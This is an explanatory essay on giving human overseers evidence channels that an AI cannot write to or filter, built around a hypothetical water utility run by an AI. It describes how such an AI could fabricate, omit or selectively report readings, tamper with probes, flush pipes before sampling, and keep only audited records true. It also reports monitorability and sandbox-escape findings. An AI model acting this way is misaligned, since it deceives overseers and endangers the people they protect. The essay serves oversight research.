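# Independent evidence channels for overseers whose data streams pass through the AI

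## When the system under oversight supplies the evidence

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people, the overseers, check what the system does and can correct or stop it. Evidence reaches them through an evidence channel, the whole path from an event to the overseers. An instrument or a witness registers the event, a message carries the record, an archive keeps it, and someone interprets it. If the AI under oversight (the overseen system) operates this channel, its own reports become the main evidence about its conduct, and the overseers cannot use them to check it. Versions of this problem arose in mine safety, water monitoring, financial audit and arms inspection long before they arose in AI. An independent channel is one that the overseen system cannot write to or filter at any stage.

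### One fact on its way to a board

In a hypothetical regional water utility, an AI runs operations: it reads the sensors, sets the pumps and chemical doses, writes the logs, answers customers and drafts a weekly report for a human board. The water industry is already discussing parts of this arrangement. Water Online's September 2026 column *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector* describes advocates who expect generative AI to transform operations and customer service, and warnings about connecting AI agents to critical infrastructure. An industry group, the SWAN Americas Alliance, plans a guide for January 2027 on where such agents have worked and where utilities should avoid them, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*.

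A factory tank upstream leaks solvent into the river, and the plume reaches the utility's intake at two in the morning. The board needs to learn that the intake is contaminated.

The first stage is sensing, in which a probe at the intake measures the water's chemistry. The AI controls the probe's settings, so it could lengthen the interval between readings, shift the calibration or raise the alarm threshold. It could also mark the probe as faulty and substitute an estimate from a model of the river, which is reasonable when a probe really has failed. Such models also go wrong by accident. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine government agencies from seven countries, names process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes as two risks of putting AI into the computers that run essential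 services.

The next stage is transmission, when the reading travels over a network to the control system and the AI could delay, drop or mislabel it. Residents who smell solvent at the kitchen tap are a second source of evidence, and they too need a line to the board. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps human oversight as a diagram of data flows, as security engineers do for a computer application before looking for weak points. In the diagram, the AI sends its operating parameters to the overseers, while users can send feedback and reports to the overseers directly, which the paper calls an important signal in many applications. At the utility, the AI answers the customers, so that direct line does not exist. If forty customers complain about a smell of paint, each gets a polite reply, but the only record may be one row in a spreadsheet.

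In storage, the AI could overwrite the reading, delete it as noise, or keep only hourly averages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists silently editing or deleting files among the things AI agents may do. But AI systems also produce extensive logs and intermediate outputs, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that these make their work more auditable than the same work by people. This advantage depends on who can edit the log, because a complete record protects the board no better than a thin one if the AI can rewrite it.

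The last stage is interpretation. Two hundred sensors read once a minute produce about two million readings a week, which no board will look at, so someone has to condense them. At the utility, the AI does this, with summaries such as "brief sensor anomaly at the north intake, resolved." Choosing what overseers should see is hard even when everyone acts in good faith. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that signals can drift or emerge only in aggregate, and treats the choice of which signals to provide as an open challenge.

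### Fabrication, omission, selection and error

The AI's report could mislead the board in four ways. The AI could fabricate readings that no probe produced, or omit the solvent from the report. It could select true figures that together give a false impression. It could also make an honest error, wrongly classing the probe as faulty and reporting accordingly.

Omission and selection are both forms of curation, which also includes summarising and ordering evidence. Curation can mislead even when every item is true. Suppose the permitted level of the solvent is 5 micrograms per litre, and the water contains 50 micrograms per litre for six hours of the week and 1 for the other 162. The weekly mean is 2.75. A report that gives this mean and calls it "within the permitted level" contains no false number, but it leaves out the six hours when people drank water at ten times the limit.

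The board faces the same difficulty in all four cases. On Monday its members read that the supply met the standard, and they would have read the same sentence if the river had been clean. A report helps distinguish two states of the river only to the extent that its content would differ between them, and here it would not. The AI's reasons might show in the raw readings or in what an engineer could find inside the model, but the board has neither. Asking the AI again does not help much, because the answer comes through the same channel, and an AI that has made an honest mistake will repeat it.

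There is good reason to treat the four cases together for detection, even though they differ once the board has to decide whether to recalibrate a probe or shut down the AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, takes a similar approach. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it functions as intended. The primer includes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring should catch. AI agents have made deliberately false reports in experiments, but the board would face the same problem without deliberate deception. The problem can also arise without AI. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

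### Independence at each stage

Ditz and colleagues adopt four requirements for effective oversight from earlier work. Overseers need epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and of what their interventions will do), the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. The utility's board can order the intake shut, acts freely and means well, but it lacks epistemic access and cannot gain it by studying the reports it has more closely.

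An independent channel would supply it, but a channel can be independent at one stage and not at others. The table traces four channels the utility might have.

| Channel | Sensing | Transmission | Storage | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake probe | AI holds the settings | AI's network | AI's database | AI's weekly report |
| Customer complaints | Residents | AI answers the line | AI's database | AI's weekly report |
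| County laboratory sample, result emailed to the utility | Laboratory | AI reads the inbox first | Laboratory keeps a copy | AI's weekly report |
| County laboratory sample, chemist telephones the board's chair | Laboratory | Chemist | Laboratory keeps a copy | Chemist and chair |

Only the last of these is an independent channel. The emailed result is not, even though the AI has no part in the chemistry and the laboratory keeps a true copy on file. The board will not ask for that copy unless something prompts it to, and the AI controls what would prompt it. Whether the laboratory's test gives the board an independent channel therefore depends on who receives the result.

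An overseer can also depend on an AI through work the AI did earlier. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its AI systems lack the ability to scheme against their developers. The review objected that AI systems may contribute to the code, monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, which would make oversight circular and open to subversion by an AI. If the utility's AI wrote the program that files the laboratory's results, the board should count that program as the AI's, even if it was written long ago.

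An AI that cannot write to a channel may still be able to influence it. The AI cannot alter the chemist's result, but it runs the pumps and could flush the pipe behind the sampling tap an hour before the technician arrives. It also drafts the budget that pays for the samples. It could write an entirely accurate briefing on the laboratory's past false alarms so that the chair hesitates when the laboratory calls.

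However, the channel should not be free of all influence from the AI, because the board is trying to learn how the AI handles the water. A thermometer in another county would be beyond the AI's influence, but it would tell the board nothing useful. It matters how the AI affects the laboratory's result. If the AI keeps solvent out of the whole supply, the result should reflect that. If it cleans only one pipe, the result can be correct for the sample but wrong for the town's supply. A board can deny the AI write access by arranging who holds which keys and who calls whom. Limiting the AI's ability to clean only what will be sampled is harder, and calls for sampling at times and places that the AI cannot predict.

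### Sentinels and bioindicators

Coal miners used to carry caged canaries underground because the birds breathed the same air and collapsed from carbon monoxide sooner than the miners did. A miner could see the warning by looking at the cage, without a gauge or message. The canary was a sentinel, an organism or, by extension, any detector that shares an exposure with what people care about and shows harm early. A bioindicator is a species or community whose presence, health or chemical content reveals the state of its environment. Insect larvae in a stream bed, for example, become scarce when the water is foul. One animal can be both a sentinel and a bioindicator. At the utility, fish in a tank fed from the intake would be sentinels, and their sensing would not depend on the AI's software. But if the tank were watched only through a camera that the AI operates, the channel would no longer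 be independent. Little published work connects sentinel monitoring with AI oversight, so the parallel is an inference from how the two kinds of channel are built, and no one has tested it.

### Why the question presses in 2026

AISI published two reports in 2026 on how well people can see what AI systems do. For the May report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They examined five sources of oversight signal: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought (the step-by-step text that current models write while they work), its internal activations, the form in which it stores memories, and training meant to make it honest.

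Existing oversight techniques largely work for today's systems, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's summary of the report. But they depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read and having only a limited ability to game their tests. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and finds the newer methods too immature to compensate. Some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

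The experts disagreed about whether watching a system's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor's 2026 summary for the forum LessWrong describes watching actions alone as a minimum, useful where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Little that the utility's AI might do would be obviously incriminating. If it marked a probe as faulty, for example, it would be doing something that good operators also do.

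*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) followed the forecast with measurements from AISI's tests of new models before release. Many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

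A second test measured undetected escapes from sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. The monitor checked the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If refusals were as common in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

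Developers report similar findings. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise the second. The team calls both measures imperfect but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Models may be getting safer at the same time, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, but overseers with weaker signals are less able to tell.

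A common response is to have one AI monitor another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical practice, with the monitor reviewing the agent's actions and reasoning text. At the utility, a second AI could check all two million readings, which the board cannot do, but it would be checking the readings that the first AI had stored.

The signals AISI examined come from the AI system's own text, activations and actions. Solvent in a reservoir is evidence from outside the system, so it stays just as useful to an overseer if a model learns to reason without writing. But outside evidence has limits. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) assessed how far public information could reveal an AI that had escaped control, and found the method strongest where the AI's acquisition of outside resources leaves traces in public systems. The most diagnostic signals are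 in closed records, which an outside monitor cannot see without binding powers of access. Dead fish at the intake would show the board that the water was bad on Tuesday night, but the board would still need the AI's records to find out why the weekly report called it an anomaly.

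## What an overseer can learn from reports the AI selects

The utility's Monday report would have been the same whether the river was clean or contaminated. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds that a claim is true after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. For the Monday report the ratio is 1, so the odds that the river is contaminated stay the same.

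Suppose the board has closed the treatment plant after the spill and puts the probability that it is safe to restart at 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. If the AI reports "safe" for 95% of safe plants and 5% of unsafe ones, a "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the board's probability to about 0.89. If the AI reports "safe" whatever the plant's condition, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.3. A longer report with more figures also leaves it at 0.3 if the AI would have written the same report in either case.

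Curated evidence usually falls between these extremes. The AI may report true results from real tests but choose which tests to run or which results to show. Economists have worked out what a rational reader can learn in each case.

### When the sender designs the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. The same numbers apply to the closed plant. The board approves a restart if it thinks the probability that the plant is safe is at least 0.5, a threshold that suits a board that regards a wrong restart and a needless closure as equally bad. The AI aims only to get approval. It cannot falsify a result, but it decides where, when and how to test.

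Without a test, the board refuses every plant, and with a perfect test it approves only the 30% that are safe. The AI's best design is a lenient test that every safe plant passes and that an unsafe plant passes three times in seven. A single water sample, taken at an hour when the solvent often does not show, might work this way. Of 100 plants, the 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A plant that passes is therefore safe with a probability of exactly 0.5, which is enough for the board to approve it. The board approves 60 plants, half of them unsafe.

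The board knows how the AI designed the test and why, and it applies Bayes' rule correctly. The rule requires only that the board's probabilities after the test average out to its prior of 0.3. They do, since 60% of cases end at 0.5 and 40% at zero. The same requirement limits the AI's approval rate to the prior divided by the board's threshold, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

| Test and threshold | Approvals per 100 plants | Wrong approvals | Correct decisions |
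|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Test that is always right | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| AI designs the test, board requires 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| AI designs the test, board requires 0.9 | 33 | 3 | 97 |

In the third row, the board makes as many correct decisions as it would with no test. The fourth row extends the calculation to a board that commits in advance to a stricter standard. The AI must then design a much more informative test to win any approvals. However, the board has to keep that commitment and refuse a plant that it thinks is 80% likely to be safe.

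Adding more facts to the report does not necessarily help. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model the sender as an AI and the message as a report on many yes-or-no facts. The human scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI scores a point each time the human guesses "yes", whether or not that is correct. If the facts are independent, the AI's best policy leaves the human with the same expected score as no report. If the facts are related, the report may raise the human's expected score, but by at most half the gap to a perfect score. Someone who would get 7 out of 10 facts right on average without the report could average at most 8.5 with it.

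These results assume that the reader knows how the sender chose the test and that the sender reports the outcome faithfully. The utility's board can't count on either. If it believes a test is thorough when every plant passes, it will approve all 100 plants and be wrong about 70, which is far worse than ignoring the test. *Friend or Foe* (2025) drops the assumption of faithful reporting. In its model, a misaligned AI can lie while sending each message as often as an aligned AI would. The board could not catch such an AI by counting how often it reports "safe", because only its choice of which plants to call safe would differ from an aligned AI's.

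An AI might learn to report persuasively without planning to. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the persuasion model to what AI systems report about their own compliance with instructions. Developers commonly train these systems on human ratings, and people tend to rate an answer highly if it leaves them believing that the system complied. The paper argues that training therefore makes the reports more likely to produce that belief. It also draws on information theory to show that even a perfectly rational reader cannot recover facts about the system's behaviour that left no trace in the text.

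### When the sender can stay silent

The board is better off if the AI can hide evidence but not forge it. Suppose the county laboratory issues a sealed certificate grading the water from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with all grades equally likely. The AI decides whether to forward it and wants the board to expect as high a grade as possible.

If the AI never forwarded certificates, the board would expect a grade of 3, so an AI holding a 4 or a 5 would do better to forward it. Once the board knows this, silence means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an AI holding a 3 will forward it too. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so the AI forwards a 2 as well. Only the worst grade then goes unreported, and the board correctly infers a 1 from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this result in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents the argument, usually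 called unravelling, in terms of firms.

Unravelling requires the board to know that the AI holds a certificate. In 1985 Ronald Dye examined the case where the sender may have nothing to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can then pass for sellers with no news.

Suppose the laboratory takes no sample in half of all weeks. The AI now withholds a grade of 1 or 2, and the board, seeing no certificate, rationally expects a grade of about 2.6. The AI is hiding a bad result in 29% of the weeks without a certificate, but the board cannot tell which ones. If the laboratory missed only one week in ten, the AI would again forward a 2, because the board would expect a grade of about 1.7 if it received no certificate.

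These numbers suggest a safeguard that would take little effort, although this is an inference from the models and not a finding about AI oversight. The laboratory could send the chair a list of the certificates it has issued, without the grades. The board would then know when the AI had a grade it could report, and could again treat silence as a sign of a bad one. The safeguard fails if the AI can forge a certificate or compiles the list itself.

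### The guarded vault and the doctored camera

In these models, the board can learn something about the plant from any true reading it can obtain. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a case in which the camera itself shows the wrong thing. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

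Some action sequences look good on video because they keep the diamond safe, while others look just as good because they swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video from a doctored camera, the AI must in some form represent the doctoring, so it has information that the video doesn't show. The problem is to train the AI to report that information.

An obvious method is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the AI's own model of the vault into human terms. A human simulator answers with whatever a person would conclude from the video. Both answer every training question correctly, and they differ only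 when the camera has fooled the people watching. If the trainers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, since it reproduces their mistakes.

ARC tested proposed remedies by looking for a plausible case where each would fail. One proposal was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. These labels penalise a reporter that copies an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates a far more careful human observer could pass, and would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

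Christiano and colleagues also considered adding independent sensors. They thought this a sensible precaution but did not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat every sensor. They also thought it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it. Both objections are serious if the goal is a method sure to work however capable AI becomes, as theirs was. An overseer of today's systems can use a weaker safeguard if someone keeps checking whether it still works. Researchers have since built datasets for testing whether tampered measurements can be detected.

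### What the impossibility theorem proves

In 2021 ARC was optimistic about making significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge by the end of 2022. In 2026 *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, proved that one broad class of training methods cannot guarantee success.

They represent the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score that training rewards. An arrow into a decision means the agent sees that fact before deciding. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but nobody records it, so the developers cannot reward an answer according to whether the sun actually shone. Sunshine is therefore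 latent for them, and no arrow can run from it to the training score.

The paper distinguishes truthful answers, which give the actual value of a fact, from honest answers, which give the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. The two coincide for a capable enough agent with enough information, which seems to be a reason to reward true answers. However, an evaluator can reward only the answers it believes are true.

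If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, copying the mistakes earns a higher score than honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent will then be an evaluation simulator, their general term for ARC's human simulator. Their main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. It has three conditions:

- The training score follows the evaluator's best guess.
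- The evaluator would be wrong in at least one situation outside the training data.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of reporting what is in the water with the goal of reporting what the board will conclude. Suppose the utility trains its AI on 1,000 days for which a laboratory checked the water thoroughly and the board drew the right conclusion every time. Both goals produce the same answers on those days, so an agent that pursues the second gets a perfect score. On day 1,001, solvent arrives at night, the laboratory takes no sample, and the board draws the wrong conclusion from the records. The two goals now produce different answers, and the training method did not rule out an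 agent that reports the board's wrong conclusion.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely that is. Real training methods may favour some kinds of agent over others, and the theorem does not apply to a method that reliably favours honest agents, although nobody has shown how to build such a method. The theorem covers only feedback on the agent's behaviour, and the paper leaves feedback based on a model's internals to future work. The theorem also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and that each question is about the value of one variable. Relaxing those assumptions could make the problem harder, since it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

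Outside evidence adds a new arrow to the diagram. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit but which stayed latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A laboratory sample can likewise let the board observe what it could previously only infer. During training, the sample reduces the number of situations in which the evaluator is wrong, although the theorem still applies if one remains. After training, it lets the board check an answer against the water itself, which is useful whether or not the AI is honest.

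### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might offer a way round the theorem. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, called a decoder, to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activations. They used it for tasks such as uncovering the hidden instructions a developer had given a model. Such a tool could distinguish two agents that behave identically, because it draws on evidence that the AI's answers may not contain.

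But the decoder learns from questions paired with correct answers, and someone must supply those answers. The reporter studied by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also had access to the AI's internal computation, and it could still have become a human simulator. One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would earn this reward without being honest. It uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that a human would find consistent with the video. This is a worst case, and ARC did not show that ordinary training would produce such a reporter. The example shows why a decoder's success on questions people can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't check.

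Even a perfect decoder could reveal only what the AI represents. Friedl and colleagues describe an honest football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and wrongly calls a player offside. Similarly, if the utility's AI has mistaken a working probe for a broken one, an accurate reading of its internals will show that it represents the probe as broken, and the town will still be drinking solvent. Interpretability could help the board find out whether the AI was lying, but a water sample is better evidence of what was in the pipes.

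### Setting one AI against another

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 507 decisions by human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the AI's arguments, and the researchers arranged for about half to start from a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

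This is evidence that opposition helps, but guessing would have scored 50%, and more than two judges in five were still wrong after the debate. Weighted voting among judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. With AI judges, the results were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. An overseer who replaces the human judge with a weaker AI cannot assume the result will be the same as with humans.

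In earlier experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat a single adviser in that setting by bringing evidence from the passage to the judge's attention, while gains in mathematics, coding and logic have been smaller. At the utility, two debaters could point the board to a buried reading, but not to one that the AI had already overwritten.

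Theory supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AIs, each with different goals. It assumes that some weighted combination of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, a doctor might consult models that each favour one company's drugs. If every company has a model in the market, the biases cancel in the average. Under this assumption, and provided that a perfectly aligned AI could guide the user to the best action, competing AIs will do so in every equilibrium. But if every AI consulted at the utility favours keeping the plant open, no weighting removes the bias. Competition also cannot supply an observation that neither the user nor any of the AIs made, because the "best action" is the best one given what they have observed.

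Debaters can also curate without lying. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed a protocol in which one AI reports a probability for each step of a computation and a second AI may challenge any report. The judge tolerates small errors. By leaning slightly within that tolerance, a debater can win with a correct answer while also conveying information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The formal result is about information that reaches the judge, and does not show that the judge comes to believe anything false. But the debater is free to choose among true claims that would all win, and the utility's AI used the same freedom when it reported a weekly average. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a persistent lean across rounds, which narrows this freedom but gives the judge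 more work.

The same protocol depends on a source outside the debate. When the second AI challenges a step that rests on outside information, the judge settles it by consulting an oracle, which in the theory represents human judgement or external feedback such as search results and sensor observations. The mathematics takes the oracle's answers as given. At the utility, the judge would need a measurement of the water from outside the AI's own database to settle a dispute over whether the probe had failed.

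## How much a second source of evidence adds

Suppose the county laboratory now tests the utility's water once a week, and a chemist telephones the board's chair when a sample looks bad. The AI cannot alter or add to these reports, but the board still has to decide how much to trust them. We can estimate this using elementary probability and invented figures for the utility. Each calculation depends on an assumption that could fail through bad luck or because an AI with something to hide undermines it.

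### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

A channel's sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a problem, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when there isn't. Suppose the chemist has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that in 2% of weeks the water is contaminated and the AI doesn't report it.

Of 1,000 weeks, 20 are contaminated, and the chemist calls in 12 of those and in 49 of the 980 clean weeks. The chair gets 61 calls, of which 12 are right, so a call raises the probability of contamination from 2% to about 20%. The 939 weeks without a call include 8 contaminated ones, so silence lowers the probability to about 0.9%. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.05, or 12, for a call and 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, for silence.

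Four calls in five are false, but a 20% chance of solvent in the supply easily justifies another sample. If that sample also looks bad, the probability rises to about 75%, and a third bad sample raises it to 97%. These figures assume the samples are independent, meaning that for a given true state of the water, an error in one sample doesn't make an error in another more likely.

They also depend on the sensitivity being 0.6 in the case the board fears, but the laboratory probably estimated that figure from ordinary accidents. If the AI flushes the sampling pipe beforehand, the sensitivity might fall to 0.1. A call would then raise the probability only to about 4%, and silence would leave it almost unchanged.

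A channel can also stop working without anyone noticing. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this possibility using a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each further witness who agrees lowers that probability, because a large group of witnesses is much more likely to be unanimous in a biased line-up than in a fair one. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

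The same thing happens at the utility when the chemist doesn't call. Suppose the board is worried about a slow leak that would contaminate the water every week, and there is a 1% chance that the chemist has the wrong telephone number for the chair. If the board ignored the chance of a wrong number, eight weeks without a call would lower its estimate of the probability of a leak to about 1 in 50,000. If the board accounts for that chance, the estimate falls to about 1 in 3,000 and no lower. After 100 weeks without a call, the estimate rises back to 1.3%, because a working line would have produced about five false alarms by then, so the silence suggests that the number is wrong. An occasional false alarm is therefore useful evidence that the chemist can still reach the chair.

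### Common-cause failure

The board adds two more channels: a fish tank supplied with water from the intake and watched by the county, and a complaints line that rings at the county's health office. Each of the three channels misses 40% of contaminations. If they fail independently, all three miss a given contamination with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064.

A common-cause failure is one event or influence that disables several channels at once. A county budget cut could end all three channels. All three could also miss an odorless solvent that does not harm fish and is not on the laboratory's list of tests. If there is a 10% chance of such a failure, the probability that every channel misses becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064, or about 0.16.

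| Number of channels | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Only reducing the common cause can bring the figure in the last column below 0.10, however many channels are added. For a board that already has three channels, halving the common cause helps about as much as adding two more channels.

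Engineers usually describe this dependence with Fleming's beta factor, the share of one component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. With the 10% common cause, each of the utility's channels misses 46% of contaminations. Ten of those 46 percentage points are shared, so beta is about 0.22.

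The beta factor assumes that every shared event disables the whole group, although a real one might disable two channels out of three. Analysts of American nuclear plants therefore use alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how they estimate these from a national database in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. For one failure mode of motor-driven pumps installed in pairs, about 1.1% of all failure events disabled both pumps. Among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat, fire or debris, 3.5% did. Two channels in the same building or on the same river bank share exposure to such causes as well as their design.

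The nuclear database also has fewer recent cases, with 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 and 13 for 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make the estimates harder to produce. A utility with three channels and a few years of experience would have almost no data on joint failures, so its 10% would be a judgement. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluding that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions of software fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

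Having different people build each channel does not guarantee that the channels will fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from a single specification for a missile-defence task, without discussing it with one another. Of these programs, 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two tests eight failed at once.

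People working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 180 degrees and forgot that an angle of zero also counts. Shared teaching does not explain the common faults, since those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either.

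Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 accepted programs that AI coding agents had written from the same specification in three computer languages. Programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected under independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the programs all came from one model, that share was below 30%.

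Correlated channels can still be worth having. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But because the channels are correlated, the board cannot multiply 0.4 by itself three times and report the result as its risk.

These experiments concern accidents, but the board also has to consider what the AI might do. The AI runs the pumps, so it affects the water in the fish tank, at the sampling tap and in residents' kitchens. If it diluted the supply whenever the county was sampling, all three channels could miss the same contamination. Nobody has measured how often that would happen, but the board's figure for common causes has to include it.

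### Checking records at random

The laboratory cannot sample everything, but the board can also audit the AI's log. An auditor draws records at random and compares each with a source the AI does not control, such as a supplier's delivery note. If 1% of the records are false, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that they all miss is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

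The size of the log hardly matters, so the same 299 checks would do for ten thousand records or two million. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is three divided by the share of false records, so a rate of 0.1% calls for about 3,000. Election audits that compare randomly drawn ballots with the reported result use related arithmetic. If all 299 records turn out to be true, the log may still contain false ones, but a result this clean would occur less than one time in twenty if 1% or more of the records were false.

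That conclusion can fail for several reasons. An AI that can predict which records the auditor will draw only has to keep those true. An auditor who recognises a false record only 60% of the time needs 498 checks. And if the AI leaves the solvent out of the log, the log may contain no false records.

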